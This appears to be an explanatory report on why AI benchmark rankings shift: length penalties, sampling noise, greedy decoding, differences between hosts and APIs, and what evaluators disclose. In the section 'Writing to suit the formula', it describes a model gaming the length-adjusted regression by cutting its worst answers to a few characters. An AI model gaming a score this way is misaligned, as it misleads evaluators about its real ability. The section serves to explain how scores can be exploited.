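| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 | 1 → 9 |
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 | 2 → 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 | 3 → 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 2,285 | 57.0 | 4 → 3 (tie) |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 | 5 → 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 | 6 → 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 | 7 → 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 | 8 → 3 (tie) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.4 | 1,930 | 55.8 | 9 → 7 |

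Adjusting for length moves GPT-5.1 from first to last and GPT-6 Astra from sixth to first. Without the adjustment, OpenAI's newer models appear to have got worse at answering health questions. Most of the adjusted scores are within two points of each other, and OpenAI considers HealthBench close to a noise ceiling for its best models, so the order of the middle scores means little.

On HealthBench Professional, the same nine models rank in the same order before and after adjustment. GPT-6 Astra leads with 68.2 raw and 64.7 adjusted, and GPT-5.1 is last with 48.0 and 39.6. The penalty per character is about half as large there, and the models' raw scores are further apart. OpenAI recommends this version for measuring further progress, partly because gains on it have better predicted gains on the company's other internal tests.

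The adjustment can also change how much a new model seems to have improved. In August 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with new versions of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which describes the update, reports that the new Sol scored 1.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 Instant on HealthBench before adjustment (52.1 against 50.9) and 3.6 points higher afterwards (55.0 against 51.4). The new Sol's answers were about 400 characters shorter, which accounts for two thirds of the adjusted gain.

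### Does one rate fit every model?

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) provides a separate estimate of the effect of length. It tested ten models on Chinese-language cases. Of the cases, 852 state the clinical question and 365 present a real laboratory report without saying what is wrong. Physicians wrote the scoring criteria, and any safety-critical error reduces the score for that case to zero.

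To measure the effect of length, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for concise, ordinary or detailed answers to a third of the cases. DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 500 characters to 1,900, and Qwen's from about 820 to 2,500. For each model and type of case, they then fitted a straight line through the average score and average length under the three prompts. The slopes below are in points per 1,000 characters, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

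| Model | Cases with a stated question | Laboratory reports |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.9 (5.6–10.4) | 5.2 (3.3–7.1) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 4.2 (2.4–6.0) | 5.7 (3.3–8.3) |

The average of the four slopes, 5.75 points, became the length penalty for all ten models. On cases with a stated question, DeepSeek's slope is almost twice Qwen's, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly. If the difference is real, the shared penalty deducts too little for DeepSeek's extra text and too much for Qwen's. The figures can't be compared directly with HealthBench's rates because a Chinese character usually carries more information than a Latin letter.

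The adjustment left the order of the ten models unchanged on the laboratory reports. On cases with a stated question, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 45.3 to 40.7 and lost second place to Kimi-K3, which rose from 44.2 to 45.6. These two models would tie if the adjustment were about 1 point per 1,000 characters. All four slopes are well above that, so the models switch places whichever slope is right. But their unadjusted scores differed by only 1.1 points, and the benchmark ran each case once per model.

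Zhao and colleagues describe the adjusted scores as a sensitivity analysis, a check on how much the results depend on length, and don't claim to have removed its influence. One of their reasons also applies to OpenAI's method. Asking a model for more detail changes the content of its answer as well as the length. The slope therefore measures what models typically gain from longer answers, including gains from better content.

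### When the adjustment removes merit

Suppose a grader has no length bias and rewards only useful content. If longer answers contain more of it, length will still predict success in a regression, and setting the length term to zero will remove some of the credit for that content. Hu and colleagues attribute much of the advantage of longer answers to the information they contain. If they are right, an adjusted win rate understates how useful a model that gives thorough answers is.

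A fixed penalty for length has the same problem. Suppose a reply about a child's fever lacks a warning about when to seek emergency care. Adding and explaining the warning takes 1,000 characters and earns 5 points on the rubric. After the length penalty, the reply's score rises by 2.1 points at HealthBench Professional's rate but falls by 2.8 points at HealthBench Hard's rate, although the warning is equally useful to the parent in both cases.

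The length adjustment subtracts only the points that extra text typically adds, so a model can still get some credit for extra content. KMed-31B scored 18.92 points higher on HealthBench Hard than Gemma-4-31B-IT, the model its developers started from, and wrote about 1,550 more characters per answer. That is a gain of about 12 points per 1,000 characters, and the adjustment subtracts 7.84, so 6.75 points of the improvement remain. KMed-31B's loss of first place therefore doesn't show that the extra training only taught it to write more.

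It can also be reasonable to penalize length when every word is correct. OpenAI argues that unnecessarily long answers are less useful to patients and clinicians, who have to read them. But a penalty meant to account for the reader's time should depend on how much readers mind the extra length, whereas OpenAI bases its penalty on how models' scores rise when they write more. A doctor between appointments and a patient researching a new diagnosis might also want very different penalties.

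Because the formula is linear, a model's total penalty depends only on its average length. Suppose model A writes 3,000 characters for every request, while model B writes 1,000 for simple requests and 5,000 for complicated ones, with equal numbers of each. Both lose 2.94 points on HealthBench Professional. B gets credit for adapting its answers to the request only if the rubric gives it.

A straight-line adjustment is also least reliable for very long answers. KMed-31B's developers compared two training rewards, one that added up points for each criterion and one based on a single overall rating. Adding up points gave the higher raw score on HealthBench Hard, 56.19 against 50.50, but an adjusted score of only 3.82 against 31.94. An adjustment of 52 points implies answers of about 8,700 characters. The benefit of extra text must level off as an answer runs out of criteria to meet, so the straight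 line probably overstates how much length helped. The adjusted order of the two versions is more reliable than the score of 3.82, because even a fifth of each adjustment would have reversed the raw order.

### Writing to suit the formula

Once developers know how an adjustment works, they can tailor their models' answers to it. OpenAI doesn't mention the length penalty in its models' prompts, but the formula is public. Any developer can raise an adjusted score by cutting text that adds less to the unadjusted score than the penalty subtracts. Answers under 2,000 characters keep gaining credit as they get shorter, so there is no length at which cutting automatically stops helping.

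The step that writes the final answer in the medical system *MDIA* has a target of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and a hard limit of 4,000. Its developers cut the average answer from 4,383 characters to 2,789, which would reduce the length penalty under HealthBench Professional's formula by 4.7 points. The penalty is meant to encourage developers to remove padding, but shortening answers could also harm patients by removing advice they need. If no criterion covered that advice, neither the raw nor the adjusted score would show the loss.

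A model could also exploit the regression by cutting its worst answers to a few characters. The regression would then attribute the losses on those answers to length rather than poor quality, and setting the length term to zero would raise the model's win rate. Dubois and colleagues guard against this by limiting the size of the length coefficient.

A simpler error is to compare one model's raw score with another's adjusted score. *MDIA* reports 62.7% for its system and 48.1% for GPT-5.4, a lead of 14.6 points. Its scoring formula has no length term, so the 62.7% appears to be a raw score. But the 48.1% is GPT-5.4's adjusted score, and OpenAI reports a raw score of 51.9% for the model. Comparing raw scores reduces the lead to 10.8 points. Adjusting MDIA's score for its average length of 2,789 characters would lower it to 60.4%, which is 12.3 points above GPT-5.4's adjusted score.

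The difference matters more for MDIA's narrower lead over ChatGPT for Clinicians, an OpenAI product that scored 59.0%. If that score is also adjusted, MDIA's lead shrinks from 3.7 points to 1.4, which is less than the standard error of MDIA's score, about 2.3 points.

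## When can another team reproduce a ranking?

Another team can reproduce a ranking when the gaps between models are larger than the noise in their scores, and when the published method covers every choice that affects those scores. Reproducing a result can mean four different things:

- **Output:** the model writes the same text again.
- **Score:** the new average agrees with the old one within the margin of error.
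- **Order:** the models finish in the same places.
- **Conclusion:** the claim that people draw from the order, such as "model A is better at mathematics", also holds on new questions.

A score can be reproducible even if the outputs differ, as it was when Yuan and colleagues averaged 64 sampled attempts at each AIME'24 question. A ranking can also stay the same when the scores change. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares the scores AI companies published for the same models on AutomationBench, a test of office work in business software. Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7%. Meta's figures are about twice as high, but Opus 5 leads in both. In *GYROval*, the order of models by cultural values also stayed the same while their scores moved by more than 20% of the scale.

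### Two kinds of chance in one score

Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a large pool, so another draw might have been easier or harder. The model's answers also vary from run to run. Let n be the number of questions, K the number of answers sampled for each, and x the success probability on a question. The variance of the score is then:

[Var(x) + average of x(1 − x) / K] / n

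Var(x) measures how much the success probabilities differ between questions, and x(1 − x) is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

Extra questions shrink both terms, while extra runs shrink only the second. Extra runs give a more precise estimate of the model's accuracy on these questions, but they don't show how it would do on others.

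In Miller's example, the success probabilities x are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of x is 1/2 and the average of x² is 1/3, so Var(x) is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and the average of x(1 − x) is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The table uses these values to show the standard errors, in percentage points, of a 100-question benchmark for a new set of similar questions and for a rerun of the same ones.

| Answers per question | New questions | Same questions |
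|---|---|---|
| 1 sampled | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 2 sampled | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 4 sampled | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 sampled | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Unlimited | 2.9 | 0 |
| 1 greedy, on a deterministic server | 5.0 | 0 |

Going from one answer to four cuts the error for new questions by 1.5 points, but going from four to ten cuts it by only another 0.3. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. In the reading test DROP, 9,622 questions share 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

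### Why not just turn the temperature down?

Miller advises evaluators not to lower the temperature just to reduce noise. In Miller's example, a true-or-false test with one-token answers, greedy decoding turns every success probability above 1/2 into 1 and every lower one into 0. Half the questions then score 1 and half score 0. This removes the randomness within each question but triples the variance between questions, Var(x), from 1/12 to 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

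One sampled answer per question gives the same total variance, since 1/12 + 1/6 is also 1/4. A single greedy run is therefore no more informative about new questions than a single sampled run. Repeating the greedy run doesn't reduce the variance, but sampling four answers per question halves it. Greedy decoding can also shift the expected score, as in Miller's earlier true-or-false example. For one-token answers, Miller recommends reading the probability of the correct token directly, which removes the randomness of sampling without changing the temperature.

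Greedy decoding is useful mostly for practical reasons. It needs only one answer per question, and two teams can agree to use it without choosing a temperature or top-p. If an answer changes after an evaluator changes the prompt, random sampling can't be the cause, but small numerical differences still can. If a product uses greedy decoding, a greedy score measures the model under the same decoding setting its users get.

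A limited budget can also favour a single answer per question. With Miller's values, 400 answers give a standard error of 3.5 points if they cover 100 questions four times each, but 2.5 points if they cover 400 questions once. *GYROval* cites a similar result, in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. This is a reason to use more questions rather than to choose greedy decoding, since it applies equally to sampled answers.

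In the temperature tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, lower temperatures gave scores that varied less but were also lower. An evaluator who uses greedy decoding should calculate error bars from the differences between questions, because identical reruns would make the error look like zero.

### How far do scores move between runs?

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran their nine reasoning models 20 times each with different random seeds. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points, mainly on the two small competition sets. One question is worth 3.3 points on AIME'24, which has 30 questions, and 2.5 points on AMC'23, which has 40.

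The upper figure is probably the full range between runs, not a standard deviation. If a model answers 30 questions independently, the standard deviation of its score is at most √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, which occurs when every success probability is 50%. The largest AIME'24 value in the study's results table is 8.9. Even so, two models with standard deviations of 6 points can easily swap ranks if each runs only once.

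The averages were still unstable with two runs but had settled by ten, so Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks. For their published AIME'24 scores, DeepSeek averaged results over 64 attempts per question, DeepScaleR's developers averaged over 16, and Oat-Zero's developers used one attempt.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran the same models on five computing clusters with different GPUs and memory. On AIME'24, scores differed between clusters by up to 8 points for an OpenRS model and 6 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B. Some of that difference is chance. If each cluster's score is the average of ten runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest and lowest of the five scores would typically differ by 4 or 5 points on identical hardware. The 6-point difference is not far above that, but the 8-point difference is harder to explain by chance.

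Changing the testing software had a less certain effect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% with each of two common packages, but S1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. Each score is an average of only three runs, so the 4.5-point difference could be noise.

### Which published gains survived a retest?

Hochlehnert and colleagues used the same procedure to retest models whose developers had reported gains from extra training. The table shows the average accuracy over ten runs and the standard deviation of a single run for versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B that developers had trained further with reinforcement learning.

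| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| L1-Exact | 24.4 ± 3.3 | 22.3 ± 4.2 |
| L1-Max | 27.7 ± 4.2 | 21.0 ± 5.0 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
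| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10–15% on several benchmarks, but in the retest the gain on AIME'24 was at most 2.6 points. The two L1 models did no better than the original model, as expected, because they were trained to give shorter answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues note that all the AIME'24 gains fall within the spread of the original model's single runs. A developer who tested each version once could have seen gains of this size by luck.

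That spread is too strict a test for averages of ten runs, because they vary much less. On AIME'24, DeepScaleR gained 8.3 points (standard error 2.6), FastCuRL 7.6 (2.0) and STILL-3 6.0 (2.3). Another team that reran those 30 questions would probably find all three gains again. But on the 2025 questions, STILL-3's gain shrank to 1.7 points and FastCuRL's to 4.7, while DeepScaleR's was still 8.0. Hochlehnert and colleagues name DeepScaleR as the only robust improvement in this group.

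LIMR is a clearer example of a ranking that can be reproduced on one test but doesn't hold on another. It beat its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 30.7% to 20.7% on AIME'24, but scored 0.9 points below it on AIME'25. More runs on the 2024 questions would only have confirmed the lead. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the training fit the older test too closely. LIMR did gain about 10 points on another set, OlympiadBench, so the training probably had some benefit.

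Their second exception is Open Reasoner Zero, which they describe as the only model trained by reinforcement learning to beat the instruction-tuned version of its base model by large margins on every benchmark. Their table shows it ahead on five of the six, but on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, it scores 31.6% and the instruction-tuned version scores 34.9%. Training on worked solutions from stronger models improved scores more reliably. For example, OpenThinker raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME'24 and from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME'25.

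### Two models on 30 questions

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 30 questions once. They both get the same 12 right, A alone gets another 6, B alone gets another 3, and both miss the remaining 9. A scores 60% and B scores 50%, so A leads by 10 points.

Because both models answer the same questions, the evaluator can use the difference on each question, which is +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The squared differences sum to 9. Subtracting 30 × 0.1² leaves 8.7, and dividing by 29 gives a variance of 0.3. The standard error of the lead is √(0.3/30), or 10 points, so the 95% interval runs from −9.6 to 29.6. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 13 points, because it would ignore that the models tend to get the same questions wrong.

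To see what more runs would do, suppose that 0.2 of the variance comes from randomness in the answers and 0.1 from real differences in which questions suit which model. If the average lead stays at 10 points, the intervals are roughly:

| Runs per model | A's lead on these 30 questions | A's lead on questions like them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.0 to 26.0 | −9.6 to 29.6 |
| 10 | 4.9 to 15.1 | −2.4 to 22.4 |
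| Unlimited | 10.0 | −1.3 to 21.3 |

After ten runs, another team repeating the test can expect to find A ahead. But even unlimited runs on these 30 questions couldn't establish that A is better at this kind of question. With ten runs per model, the evaluator would need about 95 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 10 points.

Smaller leads need far more questions. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions when there is no randomness in the answers and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. This calculation mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9. The example's assumptions give 1/12, which reduces the number to 727. Either way, GPQA-Diamond is much too small with 198 questions. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on it with different prompts and temperatures, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

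### What evaluators and developers disclose in 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists how often it runs each of the nine benchmarks in its main index:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Runs | Weight in index | Private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 91 | 1 | 15% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 1 | 5% | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | 100 | 5 | 5% | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 3 | 15% | Yes |
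| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 3 | 10% | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 3 | 15% | No |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 40 | 5 | 10% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | 3,000 | 1 | 15% | Yes |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 1 | 10% | No |

Small benchmarks mostly get three or five runs and large ones get one, but this doesn't make them equally precise. If success probabilities are evenly spread, as Miller assumes, the 95% interval would be about ±9 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and ±3 points on HLE-Diamond. AA-Briefcase is an exception, with 91 tasks and only one attempt at each. Its rating draws on many comparisons between submissions, but these can't measure how much a second attempt would have differed.

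Besides the temperatures and output limits described earlier, Artificial Analysis publishes the step limits for agents, the names and effort settings of its judge models, and how it scores errors. Benchmarks with private tasks make up 60% of the index. Keeping tasks private stops developers from training on them, but it also prevents outsiders from rerunning most of the index, so they can only check its conclusions with other questions.

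Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports error margins for most scores, an output limit of 128,000 tokens and the highest effort setting. It lists temperature and top-p as "Default", which may be all an evaluator can state for a model that accepts no other value. One score is 63.33% with a margin of ±0.00, which evidently leaves out uncertainty from the choice of questions, so readers need to know what a margin covers as well as its size. Princeton's *Provider*, a results page for Google's models, reports consistency separately from accuracy. On GAIA, a test for AI assistants, Gemini 3.5 Flash is more accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro (79.2% against 76.2%), but their consistency scores are almost the same (0.75 and 0.76).

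Developers disclose less about their rivals' scores than about their own. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.5 Flash states that the model's scores are pass@1 with default sampling settings, and that Google averaged five runs on two of the agent benchmarks. Most of the rival models' scores come from those models' developers. Outsiders can't exactly repeat Google's test on one coding benchmark because Google used an internal version of its harness, the software that gives an agent its instructions, tools and limits.

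Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3 Deep Think reports pass@8 on a physics benchmark and an average of eight runs on chemistry olympiad problems. Pass@8 counts a question as solved if any of eight attempts is correct, so it can be much higher than the average. A model with a 30% chance of success on every question would average 30% over eight runs, but its pass@8 would be 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%.

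Marie examined four model launches from a single week in September 2026. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark for agents, the companies reported 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3. No single experiment produced this apparent ranking. Google and Meta took competitors' scores from public leaderboards or the developers' own announcements, and several figures in OpenAI's table match Anthropic's exactly. Marie sees no harm in reusing a published score if the source is clear and the method is the same. The risk is that a company tunes the set-up for its new model and compares the result with an older score from a weaker set-up.

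Changing the harness alone can produce gaps this large. Epoch AI found that switching the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, another coding benchmark, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Published scores are easier to reproduce on simple tests. Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA scores for models from 2023 to 2025 with its own runs, and most matched closely. GPQA needs no tools and has only four options per question, so two teams have fewer ways to run it differently.

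### The same model through another service

Two teams can test different systems under the same model name. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared hosted versions of open models with a reference, its own installation of the official weights. For GLM-5.2, the hosts with the tightest output limits got at most half the reference score on 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. For gpt-oss-120b, some hosts scored 22% on a tool-use test, against 37% for the reference. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

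Noise between runs does not fully explain these gaps. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, describes an earlier comparison in which gpt-oss-120b's AIME 2025 scores differed between hosts even when averaged over 32 runs. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists possible causes, including compressed weights, different sampling defaults and token limits. Epoch AI found a case where the requested reasoning effort never reached the model, so performance was the same at low, medium and high effort.

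Most evaluators reach commercial models through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests directly, whereas most people use a chat product. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts both ways to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. They asked each question from nine benchmarks five times.

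Accuracy was 3.4 points higher through the API on average, and all seven systems scored higher that way. The rankings matched only partly, with an average correlation of 0.52. The match was poor on MMLU (0.11), where all the scores lay between about 92% and 96%, and close on AA-Omniscience (0.96), where they ranged from 12% to 63%. Some pairs from the same company changed places:

| Benchmark | Model | API | Chat product |
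|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| BBQ (social bias) | GPT-5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4% | 88.3% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.3% | 89.0% |

Decoding settings don't seem to explain the gap between the API and the chat products. Changing temperature or top-p through the API made no significant difference to accuracy in any of eight tests. Adding the publicly known parts of the chat products' instructions reduced the average absolute gap only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Wang and colleagues couldn't confirm that the API and the chat product ran exactly the same model, so part of the gap may come from a difference between models. The size of the gap may also be unusual, because they used only a short selection of especially informative questions for six of the benchmarks.

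One set of answers can come from two models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests of Claude Fable 5 in which Anthropic's safety filters blocked some prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so an evaluator who saved only the answers could miss it.

### The record a reproducible ranking needs

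A team that wants others to check its ranking should publish the following for every model:

| Item | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, date, host, and whether the test used an API or a chat product | Another team tests an updated model, a compressed copy or a substitute under the same name |
| Temperature, top-p, reasoning effort and any setting the service ignores | A difference in settings passes for a difference in ability |
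| Output limit | A model that reasons at length scores lower because the second team cut it off sooner |
| Treatment of cut-off answers and service errors, with the number of each | One team counts them as wrong while another retries or excludes them |
| Extraction rule, or the judge's version, prompt and settings | The second team's grader accepts answers that the first one rejected |
| Length adjustment, with raw scores and average lengths | Someone compares a raw score with an adjusted one |
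| Number of runs, attempts allowed per question, and what the error bars cover | A lucky run looks like a lead, or pass@8 looks like pass@1 |
| Raw outputs and the mark for each question | Nobody can tell whether the answers or the grading caused a discrepancy |

The record should also include the prompts and the list of questions, because teams don't always run a whole benchmark. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of technical difficulties. For agents, the record should also include the harness, the tools and the limits on steps and time.

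Raw outputs are the most useful item when a rerun is impossible, such as when a company has withdrawn the model. Other teams can still apply a different extraction rule, count the unfinished answers and calculate paired error bars from the marks. If the questions are private, the evaluator can withhold the text and publish only the marks, answer lengths and reasons for stopping. Other teams can then check the averages and error bars, but not the grading.
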